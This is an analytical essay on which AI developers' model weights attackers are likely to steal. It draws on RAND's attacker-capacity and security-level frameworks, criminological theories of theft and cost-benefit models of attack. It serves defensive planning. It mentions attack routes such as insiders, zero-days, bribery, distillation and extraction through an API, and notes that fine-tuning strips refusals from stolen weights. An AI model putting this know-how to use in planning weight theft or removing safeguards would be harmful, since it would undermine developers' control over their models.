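# Attacker economics as a guide to which AI model weights will be stolen

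## Model weights, the attackers who might want them and the levels of security

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Training gradually adjusts the weights, using large amounts of data, until the outputs become useful. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without permission from the company that made it.

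Attacker economics treats the theft of model weights as a choice made by attackers with limited time, staff and money. They decide which developers to target based on what each developer's weights are worth to them, how easily they can reach those weights and how well the developer guards them. If these choices follow patterns, a developer can work out roughly who is likely to try to steal its weights and buy protection to match.

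### What a thief gains and what a thief still needs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, covers only the weights, partly because so much of a developer's spending goes into producing them. A thief who copies the finished file avoids having to assemble the computing power, data and training techniques needed to create it. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Frontier models, those at or near the best capability of their day, now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

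Running a model is cheap compared with training one. RAND put the computing cost below half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

The thief also needs a few other things to use the weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so running them requires owning or renting AI chips. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights, and considered it harder to keep secret than the weights anyway, because an engineer can memorize it and many employees have to know it. Finally, someone has to know enough machine learning to set the model up. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, called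 all this "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That seems right for a company or a state, but a lone amateur without chips would have more trouble running the model.

The developer also loses control over a stolen copy. Most commercial developers keep their best models on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send queries and get answers back. They can monitor customers, tighten the filters, cut somebody off or shut the model down, but they can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machines. Training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy will still refuse them at first, but Nevo pointed out that fine-tuning, a short further round of training, removes the refusals. Recovering a stolen copy doesn't restore the developer's control, because finding one copy doesn't rule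 out others.

### Theft, leaks, publication and distillation

Weights, or something close to them, can get out in several ways, and only some of these involve a thief.

In a leak, someone the developer gave the weights to makes them public, so nobody has to break in. The two best-known cases fit this description. A copy of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in 2023, when Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked. In 2024, someone employed by a customer of the French company Mistral uploaded a model named Miqu. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that neither case was the kind of event his report was about.

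Theft means that someone ends up with weights the developer meant to keep from them. The thief may be an intruder, or an employee who is allowed to open the file at work but copies it for a rival company or a foreign state. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later report on the secrecy of training techniques, sensibly treats an insider with legitimate access as acting "without authorization" if they pass material to an unauthorised party. Strictly applied, this definition covers many leakers as well. Separating leakers from other thieves is still useful for predicting attacks, because a leaker who gives a model to the whole internet wants something different from an insider who sells it to one buyer.

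An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has chosen to put online for anyone to download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum of access that runs from internal company use, through paid APIs, to full release, with a sharp break at the point where the weights become public. After that point, users can copy, modify and host the model out of the developer's sight, and the developer cannot reverse the release. Someone who steals weights has the same freedom, but may have every reason to keep the copy private, whereas anyone can hold a copy of published weights. An attacker can get open weights for free, and RAND excluded them from its framework because guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

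An attacker can distill a model without taking any files, by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers. The second model has different weights and some of the first one's ability. RAND lists distillation as a way of stealing weights, alongside model extraction, in which the attacker tries to calculate the actual weights from the answers. Researchers have extracted one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, through ordinary API access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Successful extraction would be theft by any definition, but distillation is better understood as a substitute for theft, because an attacker who can get enough of a model's ability by querying it has less reason to break in.

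### Five kinds of attacking operation

Security people often argue about whether a system is secure without specifying the attacker. RAND addressed this by defining five levels of attacker capability, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and giving the rough size of an operation at each level.

| Operational capacity | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
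| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; better hackers trying everything at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; insiders have few resources and a great deal of access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, rich terrorist organisations, disgruntled staff |
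| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including human-intelligence and physical specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations the most capable states care about most |

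The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND presents the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and attackers in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can.

The table classifies operations rather than attackers. A skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it sprays attacks at thousands of companies and as OC3 when it concentrates on one. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A developer worried about a particular state therefore can't tell from that alone which row to prepare for. The row depends on how much the state decides to spend on attacking that developer, which depends on how badly it wants the weights.

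RAND's OC3 category combines criminal gangs and insiders because defending against either costs about the same. Nevo explained that both get past the first line of defence, insiders because they are already behind it and gangs by using zero-days, which are software flaws the defender does not yet know about. The grouping works for designing defences but is less helpful for predicting who will attack, since an extortion gang and an angry researcher have very different motives.

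### Five levels of protection

RAND designed each security level, SL1 to SL5, to counter attackers with the operational capacity of the same number. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the right-hand column lists a few of the measures it adds.

| Security level | What RAND expects of it | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart OC1 | Multifactor login, access logs, an ordinary cloud provider's data centres |
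| SL2 | Can likely thwart most of OC2 | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart OC3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most of OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
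| SL5 | Could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of OC5 | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

The wording is deliberately weaker for the higher security levels. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for facilities that run models and protect them from advanced state attackers, and concludes that developers can build them today with proven technologies.

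SL2 leaves an important gap for AI companies because it assumes no insider threat, though RAND itself calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. If a company has excellent network security but has forgotten a backup of its weights on a neglected server, the weights are only as safe as that server.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

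The report drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen held senior roles at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from government national security work and six from the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND used expert input and a literature review to list 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to non-public cases.

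The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each operational capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They revised the scores over several rounds and debated them in workshops. RAND describes the final figures as a "center of mass" of opinion and not a true average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most scored only a minority of the vectors. When an expert called an attack infeasible but there was a record of someone doing it, RAND relied on the record.

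RAND assigned the defence against each vector to the lowest security level whose matching operational capacity (OC) scores above 1 for that vector. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company must defend against all eight to reach SL5 but none of them to reach SL3. RAND then adjusted the results by hand, mostly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

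The scores are more trustworthy for the weaker attackers and for SL1 and SL2, where the experts largely agreed. They disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence clearly shows standard industry practice is not enough, but that people who think no defence can work overstate their case a little, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. The scores also date from 2024, and attackers have better tools now. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI systems of the time already raised the total risk in seven of them.

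### Which attacker, and which developer?

RAND's framework describes what a developer would need to do to stop a given attacker, but not which attacker to expect. The 2024 report states that the levels do not in themselves imply what security anyone needs, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their own framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It answers the "conditional question" of what an organisation would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a given secret from an adversary of a given capability. They mention that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its training techniques at level 2 if it thinks adversaries are likelier to go for the weights, but the company has to get that judgement from somewhere else.

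RAND's feasibility scores include an attacker's willingness to carry out an attack, but they assume that the attacker already wants the weights. For an attack to count as likely, the weakness must exist, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks, "when necessary to steal model weights". The score for an armed break-in, for example, reflects whether a state that is after the weights, and needs a break-in to get them, would go through with it. The scores don't measure whether any state wants a particular developer's weights in the first place, or wants them more than the other things its hackers could pursue that year.

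In their full risk model, Murray and colleagues borrow RAND's operational capacities, but they need four quantities to estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. RAND's scores help estimate only the third, and only roughly, because they rate single steps against an average technology company with SL1 defences.

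Suppose a leading laboratory and a small firm with a model for reading insurance claims are both at SL3. Under RAND's framework, both are probably safe from criminals and insiders but not from a standard state operation. But if a major power directs two of its hundred or so OC4 operations this year at the laboratory and none at the insurance firm, the laboratory is badly under-protected and the firm may be paying for more security than it needs.

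## How criminology explains the choice of target

Predicting which developer an attacker will target is similar to explaining why thieves take some things and leave others, which criminologists have studied since the 1970s. Theft is very uneven. Clarke (1999), in *Hot Products*, a review for the British Home Office, reported that theft claims for new cars in America in 1993–95 were twenty times higher for the worst-hit car models than for the safest. Burglars leave most of a household's belongings and take cash, jewellery and home electronics. Crime also clusters by place. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, cite studies in which half of all criminal events occur in small "hot spots".

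### Routine activity theory and rational choice

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which explains crime by the circumstances that allow it, whereas much of criminology tries to explain why certain people become offenders. They assumed that plenty of people are willing to break the law, and argued that a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian can be a security guard, a neighbour or anyone else whose presence would deter the offender.

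On this view, crime can rise without any increase in the number of criminals. Residential burglary rose steeply in the United States during the 1970s, and Cohen and Felson traced part of the rise to light electronic goods such as televisions and video recorders. Most homes now contained something a burglar could carry away and sell.

Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke's rational choice perspective adds the offender's reasoning. In 1987 they used the term "choice structuring properties" for the features of a type of crime that affect how an offender judges its ease, risks and rewards. A target can also prompt the idea of stealing, as Clarke pointed out, and the thief has to consider how to hide or sell the stolen item afterwards.

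The reward a thief looks for depends on the motive. American joyriders preferred sporty cars, thieves who meant to sell the whole car preferred expensive luxury models, and thieves after parts preferred cars with good, easily removed radios. A list of the most stealable cars or AI models would therefore have to specify the kind of thief. A gang hoping for a ransom and a government hoping to run the model might well rank the same developers differently as targets.

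### VIVA

Cohen and Felson judged how suitable a target was by its value, inertia, visibility and accessibility (VIVA). They described these criteria in a single paragraph, and meant them to cover victims of assault as well as stolen property.

Model weights score high on value, if only because they cost so much to produce, although a developer's training bill is a poor guide to what any given thief would gain. Inertia is whatever makes a target hard to carry off, usually its size or physical weight. Model weights are large files, and sending a single terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. Still, few things that cost so much to make can be sent over a network in a day or two.

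Visibility is mixed. Developers advertise their best models and publish the test scores, so attackers know roughly who has something worth taking. Where the files are stored and who can open them are much less public, and an outsider has to find out by exploring. Accessibility varies by developer and by attacker, since an employee with permission to open the file has far fewer barriers to get past than a hacker abroad.

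### CRAVED

Clarke thought that VIVA paid too little attention to motive and to what thieves do with stolen goods. He replaced it with six attributes that make goods attractive to thieves: concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. He hoped the list would help predict which new products need special protection, before they produce what the criminologist Ken Pease called a "crime harvest". Model weights are this sort of new product, though Clarke was writing about mobile phones and training shoes.

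| Attribute | Clarke's example | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Concealable | Few thieves keep a stolen Rolls-Royce, because it would attract attention outside their homes | Easy to hide on private computers, harder to hide if the thief sells access to the public |
| Removable | Shoplifters can take a few bottles of whisky, while night-time burglars take cartons | A thief can copy the file over a network, but it is large and the transfer takes time |
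| Available | There was no car theft before there were cars | Few organisations hold frontier weights, though each may keep several copies |
| Valuable | Thieves who plan to sell goods favour expensive ones | High for anyone able to run the model, lower where a free open-weight model would do |
| Enjoyable | Burglars prefer televisions to microwave ovens of similar value | Perhaps relevant to hobbyists, hardly to companies or states |
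| Disposable | Thieves choose goods that they can sell easily | Few buyers, and each needs computers and expertise |

Removability is the criterion that applies best to model weights. Pease described how robbers held up the wagons and trains that carried silver from Californian mines until the mines began casting the silver in 600-pound lumps instead of small ingots. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave, one of the measures RAND adds at SL4, works in much the same way. The weights stay just as useful to the developer, but a thief needs far longer to get them out, which gives defenders more time to notice.

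Copying also makes weights easier to steal without the owner finding out. Clarke observed that taking a pound coin from a full purse is less risky than taking it from a nearly empty one, because the owner is less likely to miss it. A developer whose weights have been copied still has the originals, so it has to learn of the theft from access logs, odd network traffic, or the copy turning up somewhere.

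Burglary is an imperfect comparison because a burglar removes the television, while a weight thief copies a file and leaves the original in place. One theft therefore does nothing to protect the developer from the next, and the developer can go on selling its model. Its loss comes from new competition or from harm that somebody does with the copy, and may bear little relation to what the thief gained.

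A stolen model is harder to conceal once the thief sells access to the public, because the original developer's staff can sign up and compare its answers with those of their own model. Further training might make the resemblance less obvious. The thief might also hide the model among similar products, as American car thieves did when they exported to Mexico mostly car models that dealers there also sold legitimately. The many modified open-weight models on the market offer some cover. A company or state that uses the stolen model only on its own premises hardly faces this problem.

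Model weights differ from ordinary stolen goods most in how easily a thief can dispose of them. Clarke suggested that how much of a product thieves take may depend critically on how easily they can get rid of it. As evidence, he cited an American study in which car theft rose in the surrounding area after police set up a sting to buy stolen cars. In *Information hot product*, Newman and Clarke extended CRAVED to information and noted that disposability can depend on local circumstances, such as the presence of a willing buyer. A stolen television has thousands of possible buyers within a few miles, while frontier weights have perhaps a few dozen serious buyers in the world, most of whom would worry about lawsuits, sanctions or being cheated.

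Sellers of stolen personal data have ways to reassure buyers who fear being cheated. VU Amsterdam's *Understanding the behavior of data thieves helps combat cybercrime* (2025) describes how the criminologist Renushka Madarie studied a dark web marketplace, a hackers' forum and a website for posting text. Sellers there build reputations through customer feedback, and sometimes a middleman holds the payment until the buyer is satisfied. Madarie also analysed more than a thousand advertisements and found that data that had already sold often attracted fewer buyers, possibly because it loses value as it circulates.

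Stolen weights would probably stay useful as copies spread, since a model runs just as well however many people have it. Their price could still fall quickly, because every buyer can become a seller. A thief would therefore struggle to make money from them unless a buyer had agreed to pay beforehand or the developer would pay to keep them private. A thief who wants to run the model doesn't need a buyer. Under CRAVED, companies and states that would use the weights themselves are therefore more likely thieves than freelancers looking for a market.

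Clarke warns that records of theft reflect what thieves were able to steal as well as what they wanted, because owners protect their most attractive goods best. Many American supermarkets, for example, kept cigarettes off the open shelves and sold them from a separate booth. If criminals rarely steal frontier weights, they may not want them or may not be able to get them, and the two explanations call for very different spending on security.

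### Tests of the theories online

Criminologists began applying these theories to computers around 2001, after Peter Grabosky described online crime as largely "old wine in new bottles". *Environmental criminology and cybercrime* (2020) recounts his view that the internet might not change criminals' motives but would greatly change their opportunities and what guardians can do.

Majid Yar was more doubtful. His 2005 article *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, which appears in the collection *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), concentrates on convergence, the requirement in Cohen and Felson's theory that offender and target be in the same place at the same time. People's routines, such as when they leave for work and which streets they use, determine how often that happens. Online, an offender can reach a victim on another continent almost instantly and can reach thousands of victims at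 once. Yar concluded that the theory's core concepts largely carry over to the internet, but that the differences between online and physical environments rule out applying it wholesale.

His objection is strongest for computers that face the open internet. It is weaker for weights on a well-isolated network, because an intruder can reach them only along a few paths, some of which run through particular buildings and people. Stealing them again requires something like the old convergence, since an insider has to be at a certain terminal, or a hacker has to get into one machine before reaching the next.

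Survey evidence supports the theory less strongly. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, used a Dutch sample of 9,161 people to measure how value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship affected their chances of falling victim to six cybercrimes. Visibility clearly mattered. The effects of accessibility and of people's own capacity to act as guardians varied by crime. Value and technical guardianship (protection by technology) had almost no effect. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) also notes inconsistent findings across the field.

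The Dutch result is probably weak evidence for or against using attacker economics to predict weight theft, although it appears to conflict with the heavy emphasis that attacker economics puts on value and protection. The survey covered ordinary people, and many crimes against them are scalable attacks, in which the cost hardly rises with the number of victims. Someone who sends a scam email to a million addresses has no reason to pick out the rich ones. Stealing weights from a particular laboratory is a targeted attack that needs separate effort for each victim, so attackers have a reason to care what the victim owns.

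According to VU Amsterdam, Madarie found that people who steal data from organisations consider how easily they can get in as well as what the data are worth, which makes poorly defended organisations attractive even when they hold less of value. These thieves also explore a network before they act, and again each time they move to another system. *Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves' Actions in Digital Environments* (2025), based on interviews with security experts, separates the choice of a victim from the choices a thief makes once inside. Routine activity theory seemed at least as relevant to the later choices as to the first. This is fairly encouraging for AI developers, who can do a good deal about what an intruder finds inside their networks, though little about being famous.

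Some evidence also suggests that motive affects the choice of target. In *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks*, Holt, Leukfeldt and van de Weijer examined 138,361 defacements of websites hosted in the Netherlands between January 2011 and April 2017, in which hackers replaced the content of a page and stated their reasons. They found partial support for routine activity theory. Hackers with ideological motives more often targeted a site's home page, while those seeking entertainment more often targeted secondary pages.

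### Do burglary theories apply to state agencies?

There is reason to doubt that a theory based on burglars describes intelligence agencies. A burglar wants something tonight and will settle for the house next door, while an agency can spend years on one target and its staff won't be arrested at home.

Defenders of routine activity theory can reply that it describes the situation in which a crime happens, not the type of offender. Cohen and Felson took the inclination to offend as given, whether it came from greed, boredom or a government order. A spy still needs a target worth the trouble and a way to reach it, and fails if someone notices in time.

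Two studies have tested the theories on state attacks, both using the Extremist CyberCrime Database, a collection of ideologically motivated attacks on American targets. *Assessing nation-state-sponsored cyberattacks using aspects of Situational Crime Prevention* (Holt, Griffith and colleagues, 2023) compared state-sponsored attackers with other ideological attackers across 246 incidents. The state-sponsored attackers were less likely to use highly visible methods and more likely to use methods that led to data breaches. They also targeted the military and US state governments more often. This is roughly what one would expect from attackers who want to take information without being noticed.

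Griffith (2024), in *Application of Routine Activity Theory to Cybercrimes in the Extremist Cybercrime Database*, got a weaker result from attacks between 1998 and 2018. Griffith tried to distinguish state-sponsored attacks from others by the type of target, whether the attack was isolated and whether it exploited a vulnerability. A statistical model with only these features fitted poorly, with a pseudo R² of 0.094 (higher is better). The best model, at 0.607, used only control variables, drawn from the attackers' motivation, group affiliation and technical skills, and from the type of attack. Griffith concluded that routine activity theory may not be the best explanation of how state-sponsored attackers choose targets.

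The test is harsh, though, because every case in the database is an attack that took place. Griffith could compare one kind of attacker with another, but had no data on the organisations that both left alone. If state hackers and activists both prefer valuable, poorly guarded targets, comparing them won't reveal that preference, and the theory would fail the test despite being right about both.

The reply about situations is sound, but it leaves two gaps for anyone predicting weight theft. The first is that a state can create access, rather than mostly relying on what it finds as a burglar does. Griffith mentions state-sponsored attackers who work through a victim's whole supply chain, in one example as far as companies that make adhesives. Poor accessibility makes theft more expensive for such an attacker but is less of a barrier, because the attacker will spend the money if the weights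 are valuable enough. The second gap is motive. Cohen and Felson could take willing offenders for granted because any large city has plenty of them. Only a few states could mount a serious operation against a leading laboratory, so predicting theft depends in large part on whether each of them wants the weights.

### Displacement

If a developer hardens its defences, the attacker may try something else, which criminologists call displacement. An attacker who gives up on breaking into a laboratory's main data centre might try another site that holds the same weights, wait a year, bribe an employee, target a rival developer or settle for distilling the model through its API. A different attacker might also take over where the first one stopped.

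Clarke argued that thieves choose particular products for reasons that other products may not satisfy. A joyrider who can't take the neighbour's sports car, for example, is unlikely to want an old estate car instead. Many police officers and criminologists had assumed that displacement, in which thieves blocked from one target move to another, would cancel out most prevention. In Clarke's paraphrase, they believed that thieves have to steal something, so if they can't have televisions they will take the next best thing. He wrote that studies in scores of settings had never found complete displacement.

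Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers later measured how often displacement occurs. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of these, 102 allowed some check for displacement, yielding 574 observations. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, they found that crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the project protected. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes guidance for police, adds that when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains from the project.

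In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd call this opposite effect diffusion and give two reasons for it. Offenders are unsure how far the new risk extends, so they hold back more widely than they need to, and they overestimate how unrewarding the crime has become.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two independent reviewers recorded whether there was evidence "consistent with" either effect, and it recommends the figures as a general guide. Each evaluation contributed between five and six observations on average, so the 574 observations are not independent tests. Evaluators can also miss displacement when offenders move to a place or a crime that nobody is measuring. Even so, the review is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary thieves always find another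 target.

State attackers seeking model weights may be displaced to other targets more often than burglars are. They have more time and scout their targets, so they are less likely to overestimate a defence and give up. They may also have better substitutes. The leading laboratories' models have similar capabilities, so an agency that can't get into one laboratory could get nearly the same capability from a rival. The hardened laboratory would still protect its own weights, which may satisfy its shareholders, but a government trying to keep that capability from a foreign state would gain very little.

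## The attacker's calculation of cost and gain

An agency that gives up on one laboratory and targets a rival has judged, at least roughly, that the rival offers more for the effort. A short formula can express this judgement. It shows how likely a theft must be to succeed before it is worth attempting, and which parts of the calculation a developer can change.

### Building the formula

V is the value of the weights to one attacker. Because attempts often fail, the average value of an attempt is V multiplied by p, the chance of success. In a hypothetical case, if a criminal crew has a one-in-ten chance of getting a model that a buyer will pay them $1 million for, the attempt is worth $100,000 on average.

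Next subtract C, the cost of the attempt: staff time, software, rented servers, perhaps a bribe. The attacker pays this whether or not the theft works. Finally, subtract the expected punishment, which is q, the chance of being punished, times S, the size of the penalty in money terms. For a criminal, S is mostly prison. For a state it might be sanctions or retaliation. The expected gain, G, is therefore:

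G = pV − C − qS

G has to be positive and higher than the gain from the attacker's best alternative. If the crew's attempt costs $50,000 and punishment is unlikely, G is $50,000. But if the crew could spend the same $50,000 on extorting a manufacturer, with a 40 per cent chance of a $400,000 ransom, it would gain $110,000 on average. A sensible crew would then leave the laboratory alone, even though stealing from it would be profitable.

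Accessibility and guardianship affect different terms:

| Term | Effect of easier access | Effect of stronger guardianship |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of success | Rises, because more paths lead to the weights | Falls, because defenders notice and stop more thefts |
| V, value to the attacker | None | Small; a developer that detects a theft might scare off buyers |
| C, cost | Falls, because the attacker needs less time and simpler tools | Rises, because the attacker has to work harder to stay hidden |
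| q, chance of punishment | Little | Rises if investigators can identify the thief |
| S, penalty | None | Depends on courts and governments, hardly on the developer |

A developer mostly controls p and C. It can help investigators by keeping good logs, but it can't make a foreign government hand over a suspect.

### The break-even chance of success

Ignoring penalties, an attack breaks even when pV equals C, so the lowest acceptable chance of success is C/V. In another invented example, a crew spending $50,000 for a $1 million payoff needs a chance above 5 per cent, while a state spending $10 million on something it values at $1 billion needs only a chance above 1 per cent. The state spends 200 times as much but can accept worse odds because its payoff is 1,000 times larger.

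Penalties raise the threshold to (C + qS)/V, where q is the chance of punishment and S is the amount the attacker would pay to avoid it. If the crew faces a 10 per cent chance of a punishment it would pay $500,000 to avoid, it needs a 10 per cent chance of success instead of 5 per cent. The state's threshold barely rises if its hackers work from their own country and its government expects no serious retaliation.

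The threshold also depends on how much the attacker decides to spend. Suppose the weights are worth $1 million to the crew, and spending $50,000 gives it a 4 per cent chance of stealing them, while spending $150,000 gives it a 20 per cent chance. The cheap attempt loses $10,000 on average and the expensive one gains $50,000. A developer that has only checked whether cheap attacks pay would wrongly conclude that it is safe.

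### Becker on punishment

The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about crime respectable. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility (roughly, satisfaction) from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Criminals therefore differ from other people in the costs and benefits they face, and the theory needs no special criminal psychology. Becker added that the approach does not require offenders to know everything or calculate very quickly.

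In the notation above, Becker's expected utility from an offence is qU(Y − S) + (1 − q)U(Y). Y is the offender's income from the crime, including any pleasure in it, and U converts money into utility. The offender gets Y whether or not they are punished, so the only uncertainty is about punishment. The formula for G adds the chance that the theft fails. It also drops U, which amounts to assuming that the attacker neither likes nor dislikes risk.

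Becker's main result about offenders is that people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of punishment (q) than to its severity (S), while people who dislike risk respond more to severity. For someone indifferent to risk, a 10 per cent rise in either deters equally, because the two are multiplied together. Becker cited estimates for seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which suggests that offenders on balance like risk.

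For weight theft, the product of the probability of punishment, q, and its severity, S, matters more than the attacker's attitude to risk. If q is zero, S has no deterrent effect, however harsh it is. Longer prison sentences would therefore do very little to deter a foreign intelligence officer, who is unlikely to be arrested, but they might well deter an employee who lives near the laboratory and has a home to lose.

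### One flaw and many victims

Becker treats offences one at a time, but a hacker can use the same software flaw repeatedly. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) analysed how this changes the attacker's calculation. They considered thieves outside the victim organisation who know of an unreported flaw in a product that many organisations use. They assumed that these thieves won't mount attacks on which they expect to lose money and, at first, that the supply of identical victims is unlimited.

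Each theft brings in pV − qS on average. Each also carries a chance, d, of revealing the flaw, after which the manufacturer fixes it and the spree ends. The expected number of thefts is 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² and so on, which adds up to 1/d. The flaw is therefore worth:

E = (pV − qS)/d

If a thief makes an average of $90,000 per theft (an invented figure) and has a 10 per cent chance of detection each time, the thief can expect ten thefts and a total of $900,000. Doubling the chance of detection to 20 per cent halves the expected total to $450,000, even if nobody ever catches the thief or blocks a first attack.

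A thief compares the cost of finding a flaw with the takings from every victim, so an organisation isn't safe merely because finding the flaw would cost more than robbing that organisation alone would bring in. If an AI developer uses the same remote-access software as ten thousand other companies, the takings from those companies may cover the cost of finding a flaw in that software.

By the same reasoning, a well-monitored laboratory has an advantage, because an attacker who uses a flaw there may expose it and lose its value everywhere else. If the flaw could still earn $900,000 from other victims and the laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of spotting it, attacking the laboratory adds an expected cost of $270,000. When Schechter and Smith allowed for differences between victims, they therefore recommended trying to be the last one a thief would choose, since the spree may end before the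 thief gets there. They also argued that organisations known for sharing what they learn from attacks are less attractive targets, and that custom-built detection works better than standard products, which a thief can buy and practise against.

Some thieves automate the attack and hit all their victims at once, before a fix is ready. Schechter and Smith assumed that if any one victim detected the theft, such a thief could lose everything stolen from all of them. Each extra victim therefore adds to the possible gain but puts the rest of it at risk. If every victim holds the same amount and adds one percentage point to the risk of detection, the thief does best by attacking about 50 victims. If each adds two points, the best number is about 25.

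Schechter and Smith thought insiders and competitors needed a simpler analysis, since both usually care about one target or very few. For these attackers, it is enough to compare the value of what they would steal with the cost of breaking in. Most people who want frontier weights are in this group, because so few organisations have any. Schechter and Smith also expected competitors to look for mistakes in how one organisation has set up its systems, which are cheap to find but useless against any other.

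### Why most weak targets go unattacked

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010, many with very poor security, yet most came to no harm in any given year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research attributed this to the cost of giving users individual attention. He compared scalable attacks with targeted ones, whose cost doubles when the number of victims doubles. In both, the attacker's reward is the number of users attacked, times the share who succumb, times the average value taken from each victim.

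Herley's example is a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign broke even, the sender also spent $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could reach 386 people, about 900,000 times fewer. Better results per target can't make up that difference. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent, only four and a half times as many.

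The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims worth far more than average. This works only if value is concentrated in a few victims and the attacker can see who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough. According to Herley's abstract, fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have more than the average wealth, so a targeted attacker after wealth does best to ignore everyone else, however careless they are.

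Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, extended the argument to weak defences. They assumed that someone attacking large numbers of people has to make a profit on average, whereas security advice often assumes that an attacker will find the weakest link. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may open the occasional bank account, for example, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts would yield. They concluded that many attacks can't be made profitable overall, even when there are plenty of individual victims who would yield a profit.

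Finding those victims is difficult. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), Herley imagines an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to be profitable, in a population where one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. This attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Few signs are that good, and an attacker without one wastes most of the budget on unprofitable targets.

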